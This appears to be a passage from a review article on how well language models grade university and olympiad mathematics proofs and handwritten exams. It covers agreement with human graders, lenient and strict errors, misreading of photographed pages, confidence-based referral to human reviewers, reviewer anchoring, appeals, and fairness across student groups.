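The models may instead have given some of the excess credit because they were never told about a rule the researchers applied. When the researchers planted an error in a fundamental step, they usually took points off the later items too. They mention that MathArena's schemes for the 2026 competition specify such overarching deductions, which suggests that the 2025 schemes did not. If so, a model that credited a later step separately may have followed the scheme more literally than the human graders did. This doesn't explain why Kimi-K2.5 gave the geometry proof a 7, since it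 accepted false statements there.

The planted errors probably also make surface matching more common than in ordinary proofs, because a damaged copy of a correct solution keeps its outline and much of its wording. The same paper reports that the scheme and reference solution raised Qwen3.5-27B's QWK from 0.49 to 0.80 on ProofBench, where the errors arose naturally, but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.30 on the planted errors. The contrast is large, though the comparison isn't exact because the model's reasoning mode was turned off for the ProofBench test.

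### Generous grading of university proofs

The proofs in *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contain errors that models made on their own. Five models each attempted 272 problems from ten areas of advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics, producing more than 1,300 proofs. The 48 expert evaluators, all with at least some PhD-level training, spent over 1,000 hours grading. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's proofs, and a third settled disagreements. Their instructions were to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it differed from the reference solution.

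The scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof with one small oversight, such as a missing edge case, gets 0.9, while one with a small but genuine error gets 0.75. Gonzalez and colleagues count 0.9 or higher as a pass.

Each problem has two rubrics. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems and lets the writer skip steps a specialist would find obvious. The course-specific rubric penalizes using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both, and human experts revised them.

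Seven models then graded the proofs. The human scores averaged 0.795, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.901, Qwen 2.5 Max 0.878, Gemini 3.0 Pro 0.855 and GPT-5.2 Pro 0.830. In their summary, Gonzalez and colleagues report excesses over the human score of 0.18 to 0.36, which are each model's largest in any single field rather than its average. Llama's 0.36 and Qwen's 0.30 both come from combinatorics.

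GPT-5.2 Pro's average excess was only 0.035, but it passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' 67.7%, largely because its errors canceled out. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 128 that the experts failed and fail about 83 that they passed.

The appearance of a proof may have influenced its score. Qwen and Llama gave slightly higher scores to proofs that were dense with mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores for the same proofs showed no such pattern. Notation explains only about 3% of the variation in Qwen's scores.

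The setup may also have encouraged generous grading. Each model had to give its score first and explain it in a second step, so a model with no reasoning mode couldn't work through the proof before scoring it. Reasoning would not have solved the whole problem, though, because in other runs, models that could write a critique often identified serious flaws and still gave a passing or overly generous score.

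### Judging only whether a proof is correct

A grader that only decides whether a proof is correct doesn't need a marking scheme, so it has no list of steps to match the proof against. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human judgments of this kind for 5,062 model-written proofs of 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. The 13 judges had competed at the IMO or reached the final stage of selection for it.

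The judges worked in a web interface that showed the problem, the anonymous proof and, where available, a reference solution. They marked the proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. They could decline to judge a proof or flag their verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. Before the main grading began, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs to find ambiguities in the instructions.

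After the human judges had graded several hundred proofs, the interface also began to show them possible problems that o4-mini had found, without its verdicts. These notes could have biased the judges toward agreeing with o4-mini, but their rate of agreement with its verdicts didn't change significantly after the notes appeared.

Two people judged about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. If their errors were independent, each person was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements happened because one judge missed an error, not because the instructions were unclear.

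Dekoninck and colleagues tested model judges on 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of them, and on 90.8% with a majority vote of five runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4% in a single run and o3 83.1%. GPT-4.1 reached only 61.4%, below the 64% it would have scored by calling every proof incorrect.

GPT-5 was therefore about as reliable as the human judges, at least on this kind of problem. Adding the reference solution hardly changed its accuracy (89.0%). Accuracy rose 2.8 points for o3 and fell 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither change was significant. Reference solutions clearly helped, however, when Ma and colleagues asked models for scores from 0 to 7, perhaps because partial credit depends on how close a proof is to complete.

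A course could use such a judge to check the scores that another grader gives with the scheme. If the judge calls a proof incorrect but the other grader gave it full marks, a person should read it. None of these studies tested this combination, but it might have caught Kimi-K2.5's mistake on the geometry proof, since the model found the errors when it graded without the scheme.

### When a model is stricter than the course

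Model graders can also be too strict. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored the QEDBench proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to the models penalizing proofs that skipped routine steps in standard calculations. Specialists usually leave these steps out, so the experts accepted the omissions.

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found the same problem in an undergraduate course on economics and computing. They chose the hardest proof question from an assignment, which had five consecutive parts, and randomly selected 30 students' answers. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini each graded every answer. Two copies of the model graded each answer separately, and a third chose the better result. The prompt included the rubric, the instructor's solution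 and the student's answers to the earlier parts.

The rubric for solution quality has six levels, worth 0 to 8 points. A fully correct solution earns 8 points, one with minor but real problems earns 6.5, and one with significant partial progress earns 5. The table shows how often each pair of graders chose the same level.

| Part | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and model | Undergraduate and model |
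|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.67% | 100% | 96.67% |
| B | 100% | 73.33% | 73.33% |
| C | 73.33% | 63.33% | 63.33% |
| D | 70.00% | 66.67% | 46.67% |
| E | 93.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| All parts | 86.67% | 67.33% | 62.67% |

On part E, the human graders agreed on 28 of the 30 answers, but the model agreed with each of them on only 10. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that later parts are harder for the model because a grader has to decide how much an earlier mistake should count. But the model agreed with the graduate assistants slightly more often on part D than on part C. Part E may just have been hard for the model to grade, so the drop isn't strong evidence that parts that depend on earlier ones are harder in general.

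The researchers read the answers on which the graders disagreed and found three causes:

- **Severity:** the model often found a genuine mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. The rubric doesn't define where a minor problem becomes a major one.
- **Skipped steps:** the model took off points for steps that students in this course were allowed to omit.
- **Unfamiliar strategies:** the model sometimes compared an answer with the instructor's solution and gave it a lower score because the approach was different. It did this even though the prompt stated twice that the answer did not have to match.

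They do not report how many of the disagreements each cause accounts for, so it is unclear which one would be most worth fixing.

The same strictness can help in written feedback. Thirteen other assistants ranked comments without knowing who had written them. In the 81 cases where both human graders had left a comment, the thirteen ranked the model's first in 28, the graduate assistants' in 25, and the undergraduates' in 15. In the other 13, they preferred to write their own. They valued the model's comments on serious mistakes but found its comments on correct proofs too long.

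### What examples and revised schemes could fix

Rubric revision seems best suited to mistakes about how steps depend on one another. In the scheme for the acquaintance problem, the last line could read, "Applies the pigeonhole principle, only if the previous step is proved." This would lower the first student's score from 7 to 2 if the grader recognized that the second step was wrong. A similar condition could have helped GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro, which both found the faulty definition but gave credit for the steps that relied on it. It would not help a grader that misses the error. Ospanov and colleagues did not test revised schemes, so these benefits are an inference.

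A revised rubric could also list the steps that students may skip. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend writing down such conventions, but they didn't test whether a model would follow them. The QEDBench results give some reason to doubt that it would. When GPT-5.2 Pro switched from the expert rubric to the course-specific one, the correlation between its scores and the human scores fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model largely ignored the stricter rules. However, the human experts used only the expert rubric, so the experiment can't show how well the model applied the other one. A direct test would have people grade with both rubrics and check whether the model's scores change on the same proofs as theirs.

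Graded examples could plausibly help with judging severity, because they show how many points graders deduct for a particular kind of gap. A good boundary pair might be two proofs with similar gaps, one that earned 6.5 points and one that earned 5. For surface matching, the pair could be a correct proof and a flawed one that uses nearly the same words. None of these studies tried such pairs.

In the closest test, Mahinpei and colleagues, while choosing their prompt, added one graded example to a prompt with the problem, the rubric and the student's answer. On long proofs, agreement with the human grader on solution quality fell from 35% (95% interval 15–55%) to 13% (0–28%). For proofs without mistakes, it fell from 48% to 5%. The samples were small and the intervals overlap, but the result is a reason to test examples before using them. The model may have treated the one example as the standard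 for every proof, which several examples with different scores might prevent. Zhao and colleagues did succeed with five retrieved examples, but their induction proofs had a common structure.

Another approach, MABGrader by Ospanov and colleagues, has the model write the best case it can for each score from 0 to 7. The model then rates how fair each case is, rating the promising ones most often, and picks the score whose case is rated highest. This raised QWK from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. Simply rating every case five times gave Qwen 0.56, so most of its gain comes from considering all the scores.

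MABGrader can also make a generous grader too strict. Qwen's scores went from an average of 1.81 points too high to 0.98 too low, partly because the system chooses the lower score when two cases are equally convincing. The researchers used the same 48 proofs to choose one of the system's settings, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new proofs.

Correct proofs that take another route are probably the hardest to grade correctly with either method. The model in the proof course did not follow a clear instruction to accept other approaches, and a graded example can show only a route that some earlier student took. Giving points for milestones that a student may reach by any approach, as Mahdavi and colleagues did, should help when the routes share intermediate results, but the two proofs of the acquaintance problem share almost none.

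None of these studies measures this error separately. All the proofs in the olympiad study began as copies of a reference solution, so none of them takes an independent route. QEDBench counts the valid proofs that models rejected, but not how many of those took an unusual route. An instructor could test a grader by collecting correct proofs that reach the same statement by different methods and having it grade them all with the same scheme. Any proof that loses points shows where the scheme is too narrow. After a person corrects its score, that proof can also serve as a graded example when another student takes the same route.

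## Use in courses: handwriting, doubtful cases and human review

Most of the experiments so far used typed answers that people had already scored. In mathematics and engineering courses, students often write by hand, and new answers have no known correct score until a person grades them. An instructor therefore needs to know whether the grader can read handwritten answers and which of its scores are safe to accept without review.

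### Misread pages and invented answers

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) tested three models on photographs of student work from two university courses. In a numerical methods course, students solved extra-credit problems in groups of three and photographed their work with a laptop or phone. In a dynamics course, students worked alone on supervised midterm exams and used document cameras. Each model read the photograph and applied the instructor's rubric in a single call. The table gives the share of rubric items on which each model matched the instructors.

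| Question | Answers | Rubric items | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's errors due to misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical methods 1 | 55 | 6 | 95% | 87% | 96% | 92% |
| Numerical methods 2 | 69 | 7 | 98% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Numerical methods 3 | 122 | 9 | 97% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Dynamics 1 | 242 | 5 | 89% | 88% | 89% | 71% |
| Dynamics 2 | 112 | 7 | 92% | 88% | 93% | 75% |

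Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, averaging 95%. But on the first dynamics question, accuracy was 89% on five items, which means about one wrong decision for every two students.

Levine and colleagues attribute 87% of Gemini's errors to misreading the page. That figure appears to be the unweighted average of the percentages for each question. Most of the errors came from the two exam questions, where the percentage was lower, and counting every error equally gives about 75%. Either way, a better rubric could have prevented only a minority of the errors.

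Blurred and rotated photographs caused many of the errors. The model sometimes skipped or invented a line. In one case, a model transcribed a complete and correct calculation from a sideways photograph, though the student had not written it. The invented text sometimes resembled the reference solution in the prompt. Gemini gave undeserved credit about 2.5 times as often as it withheld credit that a student had earned.

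*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in calculus courses at the University of California, Irvine. When a student left an answer box blank or nearly blank, GPT-4.1 mini sometimes filled it with a full solution. Printing the words "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes reduced this. The model also occasionally corrected students' mistakes while transcribing their work, despite instructions not to.

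Levine and colleagues suggest showing students the transcription before they submit. A student can spot a misread minus sign in seconds, while an instructor would have to compare every page with its transcription.

The program could not retrieve graded examples in these two courses because the platform gave each student different numbers. Even if the questions had been identical, the program might have misread an answer and retrieved the wrong examples.

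### Scores on real quizzes and exams

At Irvine, the teaching assistants' scores remained official, and students received the model's scores and comments for reference. On 3,945 answers from spring 2025, the model's scores averaged 0.40 points below the assistants'. Depending on the quiz, 68% to 86% of the model's scores were within one point of the assistants', which is a loose standard because a question could be worth as little as 3 points.

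Yu and colleagues also had more than 20 reviewers, from high-school to graduate students, check 3,851 of the model's evaluations. The reviewers' scores were within a point of the model's over 90% of the time, but they used the model's rubric and could see its output, which probably raised the agreement. They judged 10.7% of the evaluations incorrect. Apart from misreadings, the model erred mainly by penalizing valid methods that the rubric didn't list and by giving credit for familiar-looking steps with faulty reasoning, as graders also do with proofs.

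Newer models had difficulty grading a discrete mathematics exam that included proofs. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six model configurations grade 28 students' answers to seven questions. A strict prompt required complete justifications, while a liberal one allowed credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation or presentation. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, per question and for the whole exam.

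| Grader | Per question, strict | Per question, liberal | Whole exam, strict | Whole exam, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

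The liberal prompt helped every model, but Sapkota and Murshed added it after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, so new exams would be a fairer test. With the strict prompt, the errors mostly added up across the exam instead of canceling out. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was off by 2.29 points per question, or 16.0 over seven questions, and its average error on the whole exam was almost exactly that.

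Even the lowest error, 8 points, is large for this class. The published figures imply that the human totals spanned about 30 points. If they followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was roughly 7.5 points, and giving every student the class average would have produced a root mean square error of the same size, compared with 10.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between Gemini's totals and the human totals also fell from 0.58 to 0.34 with the liberal prompt, although with 28 students that drop could be chance.

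A much better result comes from a computer graphics midterm in Saudi Arabia, which students answered by hand in Arabic and English. For *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 60 papers and compared 20 of them with human scores. The correlation was 0.97 and the mean absolute error was 0.85 marks out of 20. On average, the model scored papers 0.68 marks higher than the human grader, and it was least reliable on drawings. A quarter of the marks were for multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. AlGhamdi also taught the course, wrote the detailed marking scheme and was the only human grader, so the scheme probably matched the human judgments unusually well.

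### Sending doubtful answers to a person

A language model that makes grading mistakes can still save work if most of them are in its low-confidence scores. A program accepts the high-confidence scores and sends the other answers to a person. Coverage is the share of scores the program accepts.

Suppose a class hands in 200 answers. The grader is right on 96% of the 100 answers it grades with high confidence, 85% of the 60 it grades with medium confidence and 60% of the 40 it grades with low confidence.

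| Scores accepted automatically | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted scores | Answers for a person | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 85.5% | 0 | 29 |
| High and medium confidence | 80% | 91.9% | 40 | 13 |
| High confidence only | 50% | 96.0% | 100 | 4 |

Grading the 40 least certain answers by hand corrects 16 errors, or one for every 2.5 answers. The next 60 answers contain 9 errors, or about one for every 7. Finding the last 4 errors would require grading the other 100 answers.

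This only works if the stated confidence means something. *CHiL(L)Grader* is a system built around that requirement. It works in five steps:

1. Fine-tune a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on graded answers from earlier exams.
2. For each new answer, calculate the model's probability for every possible grade.
3. Rescale these probabilities to match how often the model is right on a separate set of graded answers.
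4. Accept the likeliest grade if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise send the answer to a teacher.
5. Fine-tune the model on the teacher's corrections, mixed with older answers so that it doesn't forget them, and rescale again.

The third step uses temperature scaling:

P(g) = exp(z<sub>g</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>h</sub> exp(z<sub>h</sub> / T)

Here z<sub>g</sub> is the logarithm of the model's original probability for grade g, the sum runs over all possible grades h, and T is a single number chosen for each dataset. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible grades, a T of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The most likely grade stays the same, so rescaling affects which answers go to the teacher but not the grades themselves.

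The researchers tested the system on exams from a data mining course, on SciEntsBank questions that the model had not seen, and on answers from engineering courses. The table gives the QWK for accepted and referred answers.

| Answers | Graded automatically | QWK, accepted | QWK, referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 35.1% | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Science, after one round of corrections | 36.1% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
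| Science, after two rounds | 43.2% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Science, after three rounds | 47.5% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The trade-off between coverage and QWK was clearest on the engineering answers, where raising the threshold halved the coverage and lifted QWK from 0.67 to 0.84. On the science questions, the system could not reach its advertised level of 0.80. In the second round, the model accepted 43% of its own grades on these questions, although the QWK of those grades was only 0.41. A teacher who introduces new questions should therefore check the confidence scores again before relying on them.

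The data mining result is based on about 46 accepted answers. QWK on those answers was 0.46 before the model learned from corrections, but only about 3 of 130 answers went to a person in the previous round, and so few corrections can hardly explain so large a gain. The corrections were also stored grades, so the experiment didn't account for the time teachers would spend or the mistakes they might make.

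### Other signs of doubt

A score can also be suspicious because it doesn't fit the student's other work. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, used this idea on 342 first-year exams at ETH Zürich, which GPT-5 had graded. A standard statistical model estimated the chance that a student would earn a given rubric item:

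p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger students from weaker ones. If the grader gives the item a score s, from 0 to 1, the risk of accepting that score is |s − p|, where p is the student's chance of earning the item. When a student with a 90% chance gets 0, the risk is 0.9 and a person should check the score.

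When no items were referred to people, the R² (squared correlation) between the grader's totals and the teaching assistants' totals was 0.85. Accepting only scores with a risk of 0.3 or less raised R² to 0.89 and left about a fifth of the items for people to grade. A stricter setting raised it to 0.95 but left people about 70% of the items.

A rule based on risk alone protects strong students better than weak ones. If a student with a 10% chance of earning an item earns it, but the grader wrongly gives 0, the risk is only 0.1, so the program accepts the grade. The stricter setting avoids this by also sending every item that received little or no credit to human review.

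Asking the model how confident it is takes less effort. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments*, GPT-5.5 labeled its own confidence and flagged parts for review. At the selection camp for India's Physics Olympiad team, accepting every confident, unflagged score would have covered 1,724 of 1,898 question parts, or 91%. Of those, 87 differed from the official score by more than one point. The published error rates imply roughly 150 differences of that size, so more than half would have gone unreviewed. The labels were informative, since these large differences were several times as common among the parts referred for review, but about ten times as many parts would have been accepted.

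A score that changes when the model grades the same answer again also suggests doubt. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, had GPT-5.1 grade every answer five times but found no threshold that reliably separated harmless variation from real mistakes. If the model misreads a page the same way each time, its scores can be consistent but wrong.

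An instructor may also want a person to review scores where a small error could change the grade. AlGhamdi's system flagged any paper within two marks of a grade boundary, and 46 of the 60 papers received at least one flag. With boundaries at 10, 14 and 17 out of 20, the rule covers every total from 8 to 19, so it was likely to flag most papers. A margin based on the grader's measured error, which was 0.85 marks, would flag fewer.

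### Time saved and deference to the model

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no reliable threshold, so they had a person check every grade. They used the system for six ten-minute tests in two mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The reviewer saw the student's answer, all five scores, the model's reasoning and a suggested score, which was the highest of the five. Taking the highest score favors the student, most of all when the model's scores are inconsistent.

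In a timing experiment, six graders each marked two questions, one per round, both by hand and with the model's help. For each question, two graders marked the same 30 answers, one starting by hand and the other with the model's help. The help reduced grading time by 23.3% (95% interval 1.1% to 40.5%), though the paper's introduction gives 16%. The experiment didn't count the time spent on the grading keys, which needed repeated revision. If grading an answer by hand takes a minute, a 23% reduction saves 14 seconds, so it takes about 500 answers to make up for two extra hours of preparation.

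Reported time savings are larger in other courses. *Fighting Fire with Fire* reports that grading took 40% less time than with Gradescope in an introductory computing course with 166 students, with savings of 48% on exams and 25% on quizzes. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), written by the developers of a commercial system, reports a 65% reduction in grading time.

Review time alone doesn't show whether a review was efficient or careless. A person who sees a plausible score may accept it without working through the answer, and there is a sign of this in the Brussels data. Graders' median distance from the model's score was one point when they could not see it and smaller when they could, while the average stayed about the same. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen, and consider it helpful because it makes grading more consistent.

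Anchoring on the model's suggested score helps only when that score is right. It also means that agreement between reviewers and the model is no longer independent evidence of accuracy. The graders still differed widely from the model on about 3% of answers, so they were not accepting every suggestion. Some of the closer agreement may have been justified, if graders noticed something they had missed by reading the model's reasoning.

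Reviewers who defer to the model's suggested scores can undo much of the benefit of sending them doubtful cases. In the class of 200, accepting only high-confidence scores leaves 4 errors and sends 25 wrong scores to reviewers. If the reviewers catch all 25, 98% of the final scores are right. If they see the suggested scores and miss a quarter of the errors, about 10 errors remain and accuracy falls to 95%. An instructor could measure this effect by including some deliberately wrong suggestions and counting how many the reviewers correct, then fixing any they missed before releasing grades.

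Hiding the suggested score until the reviewer has chosen one prevents anchoring but loses much of the time saved. A compromise is to hide it only for a random sample. AlGhamdi graded 35 papers before looking at any of the model's output, and teaching assistants in Brussels graded a random subset without seeing the model's scores.

### What appeals can correct

AlGhamdi sent each student a grade report and a scan of the exam, and guaranteed a full human regrade on request. Students could ask at any time and did not have to give a reason. This makes appealing easy, but students still have to suspect a mistake, and they may believe a wrong explanation if it is worded confidently. Such explanations are not rare if a tenth of evaluations are incorrect, as at Irvine.

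Students also have no reason to appeal a score that is too high. In the study by Levine and colleagues, about 70% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors were in the student's favor, so most errors would have remained even if appeals had corrected every score that was too low. Scores that are too high are unfair to classmates when grades are used to rank students or fill a limited number of places.

A random check finds scores that are too high as well as scores that are too low. If 5% of the accepted scores are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong score. When errors share a cause, such as a misread symbol or a vague rubric item, the instructor can look for other answers with the same problem.

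### Errors that fall on some students more than others

Covering students' names before scanning, as AlGhamdi did, prevents the names from affecting the model's grades. Handwriting and language remain visible, however, and a student can lose points because of a poor camera. Referral may help students with messy handwriting by sending more of their work to a person, but only if the model flags pages it can't read.

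AlGhamdi cites a study by Grévisse of 2,288 answers from medical courses in Luxembourg, mostly in French and English. Language accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variation in grades, and AlGhamdi takes this as a sign that language has little effect on the reliability of grading. But this figure doesn't measure grading errors. If students writing in French knew more but the model graded them too low, the two effects could cancel out. A proper test is to subtract the human score from the model's score on each answer and compare the average difference between language groups.

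A single course will rarely have enough answers for this test. An 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups requires about 16 × (σ/d)² answers per group, where σ is the standard deviation of the score differences. At Irvine, σ was 1.12 points, so detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take about 500 answers per group, and more if each student contributes several. A department could pool answers from several years of courses to reach that number.

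### Practice work and examinations

Levine and colleagues consider Gemini 3 Flash accurate enough for practice problems, if students know that the feedback may contain mistakes. Kortemeyer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about GPT-5's unfiltered scores. A wrong score on practice work doesn't affect the student's grade, and the student gets the comments while the problem is still fresh in their mind. Undeserved praise is more harmful here than on an exam, because the student may stop working on something they haven't understood.

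For exams, *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the model's full-credit grades and having people grade partly correct or ambiguous answers. AlGhamdi describes an earlier thermodynamics exam whose results support this approach. When the model passed a student, it was right about 95% of the time, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved to pass.

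This rule suits a grader that tends to be too strict. Gemini 3 Flash was more often too lenient, and it could give full credit to an answer it had invented from a bad photograph, which would then skip review. Before adopting the rule, an instructor should check on a few dozen answers from the course whether the model grades too strictly or too leniently. The instructor should also send unreadable pages to a person, whatever their score.

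How accurate the grading must be also depends on the decision it is used for. After the researchers revised the instructions in response to earlier disagreements, GPT-5.5 gave 34 of 40 students in a quantum mechanics course the same final grade as the examiners, and the other six were one step off. It also picked the same five students for the Olympiad team as the examiners. But in an earlier selection round with 350 candidates, only 7 of its top 10 were in the examiners' top 10, so people would still have to grade the candidates near a cutoff.
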